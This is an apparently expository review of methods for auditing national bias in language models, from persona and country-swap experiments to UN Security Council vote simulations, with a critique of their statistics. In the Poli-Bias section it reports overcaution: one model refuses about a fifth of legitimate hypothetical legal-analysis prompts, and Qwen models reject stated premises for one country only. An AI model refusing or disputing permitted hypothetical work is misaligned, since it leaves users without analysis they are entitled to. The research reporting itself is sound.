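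In math, DeepSeek ranked Chinese names first and Russian names second under every combination of language and script. GPT-4o-mini's ranking depended heavily on the script. In Thai prompts, it ranked Chinese names sixth in Thai script and first in Latin letters. Authenticity rankings were less stable in both models, and GPT-4o-mini moved Thai names from last in English to first in Thai. An audit that uses only English prompts and romanized names could miss such reversals.

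In both models, Russian names always combined high predicted math ability with low authenticity. This resembles the enemy image, in which a rival is seen as capable but untrustworthy. However, authenticity is a rough proxy for warmth, none of the prompts concerned Russia as a state, and a person with a Russian or Chinese name may be American.

This study and the Dutch one show that newer models can have strong group associations, and that the script a name is written in can change those associations. Neither study tests rival nations or provides a score for a model's bias for or against China or the United States.

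### "We are" and "They are"

An auditor can also have a model finish sentences instead of sorting a list of words. In the earlier version of their study, Hu and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The published version covers 77 models, but the figures below come from the earlier one. For each model, the researchers collected about 2,000 usable sentences and had a separate classifier label each one positive, neutral or negative.

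They measured ingroup solidarity as the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive divided by the odds that a "They are" sentence is. Suppose 500 of 1,000 "We are" sentences are positive and 341 of 1,000 "They are" sentences are. The odds ratio is then

(500/500) / (341/659) ≈ 1.93

Outgroup hostility is the same calculation for negative sentences, with "They are" in the numerator. Both calculations adjust for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The pooled results were 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. The paper describes 1.93 as "93% more likely", but 93% is the increase in the odds. In the example, positive sentences are only 47% more common after "We are" (500 against 341).

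Human writing has the same pattern. In four large collections of web text used to train language models, the pooled odds ratios were 1.68 and 1.69. Sentences that begin with "We are" are often written by a company or club praising itself, so some of the gap probably reflects who writes "we" and why, rather than hostility to anyone.

Models trained to follow instructions generally had smaller gaps than base models, but most of them needed a different prompt, which included a random sentence from the web as context. Hu and colleagues therefore also compared tuned and untuned models of the same size in three model families. Tuning reduced outgroup hostility but had no significant effect on ingroup solidarity. A tuned model might likewise stop insulting Chinese people but still flatter Americans, and a test that measures only insults would miss the remaining bias.

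*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to ten Chinese models with prompts in Mandarin. The 2026 version reports that tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment but gaps in toxicity were more persistent, so an auditor should score both.

Hu and colleagues also tested where the bias comes from by training small models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. This raised the odds ratio for solidarity from 1.86 to 4.61 and the odds ratio for hostility from 1.82 to 6.50. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 model on filtered versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive ingroup sentences or half of the negative outgroup sentences made little difference, but removing all of both kinds reduced the biases to roughly the original model's level or lower.

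This is good evidence that training text can cause such bias, because the researchers changed the text and kept the same starting model. It is weaker evidence that filtering would remedy national bias, because the model was tiny by current standards and the researchers filtered only the additional training text, not the text the model first learned from. A filter that deleted every negative sentence about China would also delete accurate reports of what its government has done, so a model could improve by the equal-treatment standard and get worse by the record standard.

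The pronouns don't specify a nation. A national version could compare completions of "Americans are", "Chinese people are" and "Brazilians are". This would also remove the effect of companies writing about themselves as "we".

### Assigned identities

An auditor can give a model an ingroup by assigning it a persona. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) assigned values instead of nationalities. In English, German and French, they told ChatGPT and two other models to value individualism. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they told the models to value collectivism. The models then rated their agreement with 17 statements about these values, such as "One should live one's life independently of others."

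The researchers measured how much assigning a persona changed a model's agreement with the persona's own values and with the opposite values. They defined the first change as ingroup bias and the second as outgroup bias. On average, outgroup bias was three times as large as ingroup bias.

*Persona Setting Pitfall*, a follow-up by Dong and colleagues, used American political parties. GPT-4o rated six Republican and six Democratic statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The last column below divides each shift by the largest shift the scale allowed.

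| Persona | Statements | No persona | With persona | Shift | Share of possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | +2.43 | 54% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | −2.97 | 55% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2.43 | 2.84 | +0.41 | 72% |
| Democratic | Republican | −1.53 | −2.54 | −1.02 | 69% |

Outgroup bias looks stronger in the raw shifts, especially for the Democratic persona. But GPT-4o already agreed with the Democratic statements at 2.43, so its agreement could rise by at most 0.57, to the maximum of 3. When each shift is measured as a share of the largest possible shift, ingroup and outgroup bias are almost equal. The same limit might explain part of the threefold difference in the earlier study.

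The personas also included opinions. The Republican prompt, for example, told the model to believe that government should provide fewer services, and the shifts were much smaller without such descriptions. Rejecting a Democratic policy also isn't the same as disliking Democrats. Both studies show that a model will take a side when told to, but they provide little evidence about hostility toward people.

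### Nationality personas

In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) assigned 193 nationalities to five models. They gave the models 516 adjectives, from "peaceful" to "inhospitable and warlike", and asked which nation each one brought to mind. For each country or region, they calculated the percentage of its mentions that came in response to positive adjectives. They used equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives, so 50% is roughly neutral.

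Across all personas, GPT-4o's rate was 63% for Western Europe, the United States and similar countries, and 44% for Eastern Europe. Qwen2-7B, a Chinese model, had rates of 60% and 35%. GPT-4o's rates are probably a little too high for every region, because it declined to answer about 7% of the time, nearly always when the adjective was negative.

Some personas' rates reflected national rivalries. In the 2024 version of the study, which covered four of the models, the American persona had its lowest rate for Russia, the Russian persona for Ukraine, and the Indian persona for Pakistan, while all three had high rates for their own countries. These rankings include countries with as few as five mentions, for which a single answer changes the rate by up to 20 percentage points.

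The researchers also asked the American persona directly whether its opinion of each country was favorable, and compared the answers with a Gallup survey of Americans. The table shows results for seven of the ten countries, averaged over the four models. China was not among the ten.

| Country | Americans with a favorable view | Favorable answers from American persona | Persona's positive rate in adjective test |
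|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 100% | 8% |
| Japan | 81% | 100% | 88% |
| India | 70% | 100% | 22% |
| Mexico | 59% | 100% | 6% |
| Russia | 9% | 0.75% | 10% |
| North Korea | 9% | 0% | 0.7% |

The direct answers rank countries in nearly the same order as Americans do, but where a majority of Americans hold a view, nearly all the answers express it. One would expect this from a model predicting a typical American's opinion. If 59% of Americans view Mexico favorably, "favorable" is the best single guess, and a model that always makes the best guess will give that answer in every run.

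The adjective test can give very different results for the same persona. The 8% for the United Kingdom is hard to interpret as American hostility. The adjectives came from a website that drew mostly on old books, and one of them, "perfidious", has been a cliché about Britain for centuries. An auditor should check which words produce a low rate before attributing it to prejudice.

Kamruzzaman and Kim say their prompts simulate how a persona might see other countries. As with other role-play, the American persona's low rating of Russia may therefore be a prediction about Americans rather than the model's own default. Simulations in which a model casts a country's votes at the United Nations have the same ambiguity.

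However, prediction does not explain everything. A Hungarian persona reported a favorable opinion of the United States in 99.6% of runs, but only 44% of Hungarians did in a Pew survey. The model might be wrong about Hungarians, or the persona's answers might reflect the model's own default. A preference that persists across very different personas, such as the one for Western countries, is better evidence of a default than a single persona's answers.

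An auditor can test more directly whether a persona's rating reflects the model's own rating or a prediction about the group by also asking for each without the persona. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with an American persona rates China 30 out of 100. In separate fresh conversations with no persona, it predicts that the average American would rate China 32 and gives its own rating as 60. The persona's 30 then looks like a prediction about Americans. If the model's own rating were also 30, the persona would have changed nothing, and the low rating would be much more likely to affect ordinary users.

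## The same conflict or policy with the country names changed

Changing only the country names in a text avoids the ambiguity of assigning the model a nationality, because the model isn't asked to play a role.

Psychologists used this idea during the Cold War. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, had 320 college freshmen rate 50 actions that the United States and the Soviet Union had both recently taken. The students almost always rated the American actions favorably, but they judged the same actions by a different standard when the Soviet Union took them. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated the test with American and French-Canadian students. The Canadians also showed a double standard, though a weaker one, so people can apply a double standard to two countries even when they belong to neither.

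### Canceling the effects of order and role

Consider again the military aircraft that strays into another country's airspace. In one version, China shoots down an American aircraft, and in the other, the United States shoots down a Chinese one. The auditor asks which country acted more justifiably and puts the two options in both orders, which makes four prompts. Here are invented log-odds in favor of China:

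| | United States listed first | China listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China shoots down an American aircraft | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| The United States shoots down a Chinese aircraft | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Average | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Each result combines a preference between the countries (*c*), a preference for whichever country defends its airspace (*r*) and a preference for the first option (*p*):

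log-odds for China = *c* ± *r* ± *p*

The sign of *r* is positive when China is the defender, and the sign of *p* is positive when China comes first. Each sign is positive in two prompts and negative in the other two, so averaging all four leaves only *c*, which is −0.4, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the United States. The same table gives *r* = 1.0 and *p* = 0.6, so this model's answers depend more on who was defending and which option came first than on the country. An auditor who ran only the top right prompt would have reported odds of 3.3 to 1 in favor of China.

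Averaging does not remove a model's tendency to pick one country's name regardless of the question. To detect this, Bladon and Bent also ask a question with the opposite meaning and discard scenarios in which the model's preferred answer doesn't flip.

### When history makes one version less plausible

Swapping country names keeps the rest of the wording the same, but it can change what a reader infers. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes this problem in human respondents, who become more likely to think a country is wealthy and allied with the United States when they read that it is a democracy. Changing "China" to "the United States" in a story about a blockade of Taiwan likewise changes the apparent motive and how likely the event seems. If a model then judges the two blockades differently, the swap doesn't show whether the difference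 comes from knowledge, prejudice or both.

Abboud and colleagues report how the model Qwen3.5-397B responded to a scenario in which a 2,000-pound bomb kills 106 civilians in an apartment building. When Saudi Arabia dropped the bomb on Yemenis, the model went straight to the legal analysis. When the countries were swapped, it first objected that Yemen's forces have no capacity to drop such bombs, then reached the same legal conclusion.

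Invented countries make useful controls because they have no history, but they may still bring real countries to mind. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports that about 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine thought of specific countries even when encouraged not to.

### Legal analysis of swapped conflicts

The Poli-Bias study by Abboud and colleagues has the most thorough controls of the swap experiments described here. Its 61 scenarios cover war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, aggression and violations of maritime law. For each scenario, a model might have to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the target. Sixteen pairs of countries were rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. Another 16 pairs were controls. Eight of these were real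 countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight were invented, such as Estrygon and Barataria. Each of the seven models answered 800 pairs of prompts.

Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and scored the inconsistency from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- framing: loaded or neutral language
- severity: how serious the harm seems
- argument: how deep the reasoning is for each side
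- normative reasoning: which legal standards the answer applies
- attribution: whom the answer holds responsible

The total runs from 0 to 15. It measures how differently a model treats two countries, not which one it favors.

| Model | Developed in | Rival pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Scenario rejected for one country only (rival pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
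| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Europe | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | United States | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

Every model treated rivals less evenly than the control pairs, but much of each score is unrelated to the countries. On a subset of the rival scenarios, swapping the countries gave an average score of 3.78, and only rewording the opening sentence gave 2.54. The swap therefore added 1.24 points on rival scenarios, compared with 0.57 on control scenarios, so about 0.67 points out of 15 are specific to rivals.

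The effect was also small in a check that didn't depend on Claude's judgment. When models rated severity from 1 to 10, swapping the countries changed the rating by an average of 0.37 points for rivals and 0.22 for controls. But the median rating was 10, which left little room for differences.

The two Qwen models often rejected a scenario as false for only one country. Excluding pairs in which either answer rejected the scenario lowered Qwen3.5-122B's score for rivals from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling the models to assume all the stated facts were accurate lowered Qwen3.5-122B's score by 1.08 points and Qwen3.5-397B's by 0.58. Moving the scenarios from 2028 to 2023, a year the models know about, raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 1.19. Much of the apparent national bias in these models is therefore a tendency to dispute implausible premises. Abboud and colleagues point out that a user still gets a different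 analysis depending on the country, but the remedy would be to train models to accept hypothetical facts.

A low score can also mislead. GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest partly because it refused about a fifth of the rival prompts outright. It usually refused both versions of a prompt, which was even-handed but unhelpful.

Argument scored highest of the five dimensions, but its score was nearly as high for controls (1.00) as for rivals (1.18). Framing scores rose the most from controls to rivals in six of the seven models. Counting only the legal arguments on each side would therefore miss much of the effect of rivalry, which appears more in word choice.

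Abboud and colleagues combined the judge's verdicts across dimensions to find out which country benefits. Among pairs in which one country came out better, 86% of the Russia–Ukraine pairs favored Ukraine and 76% of the US–China pairs favored the United States.

The second result is doubtful because it may depend on the judge. When the researchers hid the countries' names, leaders and cities from Claude in a smaller sample, the share favoring the United States over China fell from 79% to 54%, while the share favoring Ukraine over Russia fell only from 82% to 72%. Hiding names also removes knowledge that a judge could legitimately use, and the 54% comes from 28 pairs, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. Still, the study is much better evidence of a preference for Ukraine over Russia than of one for the United States over China.

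### Policies with different supporters

An alternative to swapping two countries' roles is to change which government supports a policy. Implausible versions are less of a problem with this method, because almost any government might back a harmless proposal.

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) used two such proposals, one for a shared digital platform for customs paperwork and the other for a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Both would leave existing national powers unchanged. The last sentence of each version named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. Four models rated each version ten times, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, this time also asking for a short justification, which brought the total to 640 ratings.

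| Model | Justification requested | United States | European Union | China | Russia | United States minus China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
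| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | No | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Yes | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 | 13.3 |

When the prompt didn't ask for justifications, the gap between American and Chinese support ranged from almost nothing in DeepSeek to 35 points in Gemini. When it did, all four models had gaps of 12 to 18 points. Asking for justifications barely changed the gaps in GPT-5 and Claude, more than halved Gemini's, and created a gap in DeepSeek. An auditor who used only one of the two prompts would have misjudged DeepSeek or exaggerated its difference from the other models.

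The models' justifications mostly praised both policies, regardless of who supported them. They described American or European support as a sign of credibility and treated problems such as cost as ordinary implementation difficulties. When the support was Chinese or Russian, they raised concerns about surveillance, data security, dependence and hidden motives. DeepSeek, for example, wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives".

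These reasons don't necessarily explain the scores, because the prompt asked for the score first and the justification second. If DeepSeek kept to that order, it produced the score before writing any reasons, so the request itself probably lowered the score.

Some of the concerns are reasonable, since a government might well hesitate to share details of cyberattacks through a system that Russia supports. Claude's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its penalty for Chinese support rose from 8 points for the customs platform to about 27 for the cyberattack platform, and its penalty for Russian support rose from 1 point to about 29. Gemini's results are harder to defend, because it penalized even the customs platform by 27.5 points for Chinese support and 48.5 for Russian support. All of these gaps violate the equal-treatment standard, but some might be justified under the record standard.

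Every version of the experiment also names a supporter, so the gap could be a penalty for China, a bonus for the United States or both. The prompt described the exercise as a "survey simulation task" and told the models they weren't expressing a personal opinion, which may have led them to predict how people would answer. The repeated runs covered only two policies, so they are weak evidence about other proposals. An auditor could easily add more policies, a version with no supporter and one with Brazil as the supporter.

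Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, did include neutral versions. They had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. The models rated each statement with no source and with it attributed to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, and to various language models. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement was 24.4 points lower when a statement was attributed to a person from China than when it had no source. Agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

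DeepSeek therefore had the largest bias in Germani and Spitale's study, although it had almost none in Chupilkin's first condition. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek, but Germani and Spitale also collected explanations, and DeepSeek Reasoner reasons before it answers. Both facts are consistent with Chupilkin's finding that asking for reasons can make the bias appear.

The drop reflects more than hostility to Chinese people. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the author was from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should uphold the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. This stereotypes Chinese people by expecting them to share their government's position. But DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they came from Chinese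 authors than when they were unattributed.

### Rival accounts of history

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models competing national accounts of 109 historical events involving the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. Each prompt contained a neutral description and two accounts, and the model could choose either account, call both equally correct or call both wrong. The researchers ran every prompt three times.

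They also tried several variations. In one they named the country behind each account, and in another they attached the wrong country to each. In a "debiasing" prompt they asked the model for an answer free of bias and stereotypes, and in a "Chinese patriot" prompt they told it to answer from the Chinese perspective. The table shows results for the 14 events involving the United States and China.

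| Model | US account, no labels | Chinese account, no labels | US account, correct labels | Both wrong, correct labels | Both wrong, swapped labels | Chinese account, "patriot" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 71.4% | 7.1% | 42.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 0% | 66.7% | 92.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 38.1% | 26.2% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
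| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini and GigaChat clearly preferred the American accounts when the accounts were unlabeled. The published prompt always puts the first country's account first, which for these events was the American one. But order is unlikely to explain GPT-4o-mini's preference, because the model also chose the American account 76% of the time against both the British and the Soviet ones, where the American account seems to have come second.

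A model may prefer one country's account of a conflict without favoring that country, because the accounts differ in content. On the Greek Civil War, the American account names the Truman Doctrine and describes what it did, while the Soviet one refers vaguely to "certain Western powers". A model might choose the American account because it is more specific. GigaChat chose the American account 71% of the time when the countries weren't named. When they were, that fell to 14%, and it mostly called the two accounts equally correct. Naming the countries made it less likely to choose a side, so a preference for the American name can't have produced the original result.

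The results with swapped labels are also inconclusive. An account that defends American policy is mislabeled if the prompt attributes it to China, so "incorrect or misleading" is a sensible answer. Salnikov and colleagues suggest instead that the models called both accounts wrong out of confusion. A true country swap would rewrite the event and both accounts with the countries exchanged, which is hard to do for real history.

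On the project's web page, Salnikov and colleagues say that even Chinese models prefer American accounts, and cite 50% against 21.4% for Qwen. Those figures match Qwen's results with Chinese prompts. With English prompts, the gap is 31.0% to 21.4%, or four answers out of 42, which is too small to show a preference.

The debiasing prompt had little effect. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account slightly more often with it (83.3%), and GigaChat slightly less often (66.7%). With the "patriot" prompt, which instructed the models to take the Chinese side, all four did so almost every time.

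### Mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine

*BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) compares single statements that match except for whether they are about Russia or Ukraine. The statements cover 15 categories, such as cooperating, threatening and fighting, with positive and negative versions of each. Five models rated the sentiment of each statement from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all old by late 2026.

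On average, every model gave higher scores to statements about Ukraine than to statements about Russia, both positive and negative. Llama 3 had the smallest gap. But positive statements about fighting tended to score higher for Russia.

The size of the bias is less clear. Filip and colleagues add up the gaps across categories and report a total of 1,490 for Mistral's negative statements. That would be an average gap of 99 points on a 100-point scale across 15 categories. This is implausible, so the totals must use some other unit.

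Knowledge of the war could explain part of the gap, because a call for peace may seem less sincere coming from the country that launched the invasion. But the task was only to rate the sentiment of the text. An analyst who used these models to compare news coverage would find a more negative tone toward Russia even if the articles about the two countries used identical words.

When Filip and colleagues told the models to answer as a Ukrainian citizen, scores for positive statements about Russia fell sharply in all five models. As with other personas, the models may be predicting how Ukrainians would answer.

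### Where the designs agree

The evidence is most consistent for Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine does better than Russia in both the legal analyses and the sentiment ratings, and the legal result mostly holds when the judge can't see the country names. Policies also get lower ratings when Russia supports them, although that experiment doesn't include Ukraine.

Results for the United States and China depend more on the task. Three of four models favor a policy more when the United States supports it than when China does, and all four do so when they have to give reasons. GPT-4o-mini and GigaChat prefer American accounts of history, but Qwen and Llama show no clear preference. In the legal analyses, the advantage of the United States nearly disappears when the judge can't see the names.

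These scores use different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but a country's name seems to matter more when the text provides less information. In Chupilkin's experiment, a single sentence about a supporter moved ratings by tens of points, whereas swapping the countries in a detailed account of an atrocity barely changed its severity rating. The ceiling on severity ratings might explain some of this contrast, but a model may also infer missing facts from the country's name.

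An auditor could test this by adding details to Chupilkin's policies one at a time, such as who would run the platform, where it would store the data and who could inspect it. If the gap in support between the American and Chinese versions shrank with each detail, the model was probably using the country name to infer the missing information. A gap that remained after the details covered every practical concern would be much stronger evidence of bias against China.

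## Comparing a model's picture of a nation with the record

Any gap that a country swap reveals in a model's judgments may reflect real differences in how states behave rather than bias. For example, *UNSC-Bench* (Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni, 2026) compiles United Nations Security Council votes on 469 draft resolutions from 1947 to 2025. Russia (or the Soviet Union) voted against 106 of them and France against 17, so a model that treated the two alike and expected them to oppose equally many would be wrong.

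The record standard counts a model's answer as biased only if it departs from a country's documented conduct. This works for questions about something on record, such as a vote, but not for "Is Russia irresponsible?", because no record contains the answer. A record on one matter also can't justify judgments on another. For example, Russia's 106 votes don't show whether a customs platform it supports is a bad idea.

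### Three tests based on the Security Council

In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (2026), Choi, Choi and colleagues collected 515 adopted and 66 failed UN Security Council draft resolutions from 2013 to 2024, with the votes and the speeches explaining them. They ran three tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 72B. All three tests were about the Council's five permanent members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China.

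In the direct-question test, the model reads the names of two permanent members of the UN Security Council and says which is more irresponsible, either in general or in one of ten Council functions, such as settling disputes. Each pair appears in both orders. A country's score is the share of all questions in which the model picks it. Each country appears in only four of the ten pairs, so the highest possible score is 0.4. Four models and 11 versions of the question give 44 rankings. Russia was among the two most irresponsible countries in 43 of them and the United States in 32, while the United Kingdom and France had the lowest scores.

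**Association.** The model ranks the five countries by how closely it associates them with a keyword, such as "chemical weapons", and explains why. There are 41 keywords in seven topics. For a topic with *n* keywords, a country's score is

score = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(3 − rankᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is +1 if the explanation for keyword *i* is positive and −1 if it is negative. First place in a positive ranking earns +2, and first place in a negative one earns −2. The United States, the United Kingdom and France averaged above zero in every model. Russia and China scored below zero in every model and topic.

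These scores are relative. One sign applies to the whole ranking, so the five scores for a keyword always add up to zero, and at least one country scores below zero unless all five are tied. A country that comes last in an approving answer about climate change gets −2 even if the model only considers it less involved than the others.

In the simulated votes, the model represents one of the five countries, assigned in the prompt, and votes for, votes against or abstains on each of the 66 failed drafts. The table shows votes against, averaged over three runs.

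| Country represented | Real votes against | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the direction changes

The United States scores poorly on the direct question but well on associations and votes. Its vote score is high because all four models, when voting on its behalf, supported more drafts (49 to 57) than it did (33), and Choi and colleagues count extra support as positive bias.

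The tests measure different things. The United States takes part in most of the Council's business, so it might rank high both for contributing and for acting irresponsibly. Extra support isn't always flattering, either. In October 2023, the United States voted against a Russian draft calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. A model that votes for this draft as the American representative gets a point for positive bias, but an American diplomat might think the model misunderstands US policy.

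A single score for "bias toward the United States" would therefore depend on which tests went into it, and opposite results could average out to zero. An auditor should report each test separately and give most weight to the one closest to the model's intended use, such as the vote test for a tool that forecasts votes.

### Poor prediction or hostility

A wrong vote may reflect poor prediction rather than hostility. Llama, Mistral and Qwen voted against too few drafts when voting as any of the five countries, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a bias about any particular nation. When Nangia and colleagues assigned no country, seven model configurations voted yes 70% to 99% of the time.

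This habit can't explain the contrast between Russia and the United States. On the 66 failed drafts, Russia voted against 1.2 times as often as the United States. In the simulations, the ratio ranged from about 3.5 in Llama to 9 in Mistral. All four models therefore greatly exaggerate how much more obstructive Russia is, which is the study's best evidence of bias when the models are compared with the record.

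When GPT-4o-mini voted as Russia, it opposed 63 drafts, but this may not reflect bias. A forecaster who can't tell which drafts Russia will oppose could answer "against" every time and be right about half the time. That doesn't explain the model's votes as China, because it opposed 46 drafts and China opposed only 12. The model seems to stereotype China as an obstructive power, whatever the draft says. That is a biased picture, but it doesn't show dislike of China, let alone of Chinese people.

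In an October 2026 follow-up, Choi and colleagues summarize the direction of the errors in one number. Their scoring is equivalent to counting each vote in favor as 1 and each abstention as ½, then subtracting the country's real total from the model's. GPT-4o-mini scores 3 − (32 + 2/2) = −30 when voting as Russia and also scores −30 as China.

This number depends only on totals, so a model could vote wrongly on every draft and still score zero if its errors canceled out. The possible range also varies by country. A model that always voted in favor would score +33 for Russia but only +20.5 for France. Llama's +19 for France is therefore close to the maximum, while its +21 for the United States is well below the maximum of +30.

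### The limits of failed drafts

Choi and colleagues left out adopted resolutions because any permanent member can veto a draft by voting against it, so no adopted resolution has such a vote. The test therefore can't detect a model that wrongly has Russia or China veto uncontroversial drafts. Failed drafts are also unusually contentious. Russia opposed 48% of them, compared with 23% of the drafts in UNSC-Bench, which includes 258 adopted resolutions.

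Nangia and colleagues tested 26 models on this broader set. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, also predicted votes better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.80 depending on the country. This suggests that many wrong predictions come from limited ability. On average, the models predicted Russia's votes best and France's worst, probably because France's 17 votes against are hard to identify. A low accuracy score for a country is therefore not a sign of hostility toward it.

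High accuracy is also ambiguous, since the models may be reproducing historical votes from their training text. An auditor can avoid this by using only votes cast after a model's training data ends.

UN General Assembly votes provide a record for many more countries. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models' votes with those of 200 delegates. All the models except Gemini tended to disagree with China and North Korea, and GPT disagreed the most. This comparison measures how closely a model's votes match a country's, so it doesn't test whether the model describes that country accurately.

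### Reasoning and attempted correction

Matching a country's totals is not enough, because a model could oppose the right number of drafts but the wrong ones. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculated an F1 score for each type of vote. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's votes of that type that were right, with recall (*R*), the share of the country's votes of that type that the model found:

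F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They averaged the three F1 scores, weighting each by how often the country cast that type of vote. The table shows the results multiplied by 100. Its first row, calculated from the real votes, shows what a model would score by always voting in favor.

| Model | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in favor | 33 | 35 | 46 | 32 | 33 |
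| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 43 | 49 | 41 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini, corrected | 59 | 60 | 52 | 59 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 | 54 | 41 | 49 | 72 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3, corrected | 56 | 47 | 48 | 54 | 52 |
| Mistral Small | 44 | 51 | 56 | 44 | 38 |
| Mistral Small, corrected | 40 | 46 | 48 | 37 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5, corrected | 47 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 52 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65 | 44 | 46 | 62 | 56 |
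| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73 | 59 | 61 | 69 | 67 |

Among the uncorrected models, DeepSeek-R1 did best for every country except Russia, and Choi and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can reduce national bias. The evidence for this is mixed, because o3-mini, also a reasoning model, averaged 54.6 over the five countries, barely above Qwen's 53.8. Its score of 46 for France is no better than it would get by always voting in favor. The reasoning models also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning.

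The correction is meant to supply the missing facts. A search program finds similar earlier drafts, and the model casts a practice vote on each. It then receives the country's real vote and the representative's speech, and writes a short reflection on its choice. These reflections go into the prompt for the final vote.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 16 to 18 points for the United Kingdom, Russia and China. But it lowered Llama's score for Russia by 18 points, and most of Mistral's and Qwen's scores fell too. Choi and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts confused some models. Llama's predictions for Russia had been good before the correction, but afterward it opposed only 18.7 drafts as Russia, even further below the 32 that Russia actually opposed.

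Less bias in the totals also didn't guarantee better predictions. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini opposed 24.7 drafts when voting as the United States, much closer to the country's actual 27, but its F1 score fell by a point.

### Substitutes for a missing record

The follow-up by Choi and colleagues calculates its substitute benchmark for words such as "uncooperative" from votes on the failed drafts. A vote in favor counts as 0.5, an abstention as 0 and a vote against as −1. A language model rates how relevant each draft is to each topic. The formula then adds less for support and subtracts more for opposition on topics where the country often proposes drafts itself.

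The resulting ranking puts China first in six of seven topics, including human rights. All four models in the follow-up ranked China lower than the benchmark did in at least six topics, and the study counts this as bias against China. But votes on failed drafts don't measure how a government treats its own people. China ranks high largely because it often abstains and rarely votes against drafts. The ranking also depends on the formula's adjustments, without which the 66 votes would put France narrowly ahead of China, 5.0 to 4.5.

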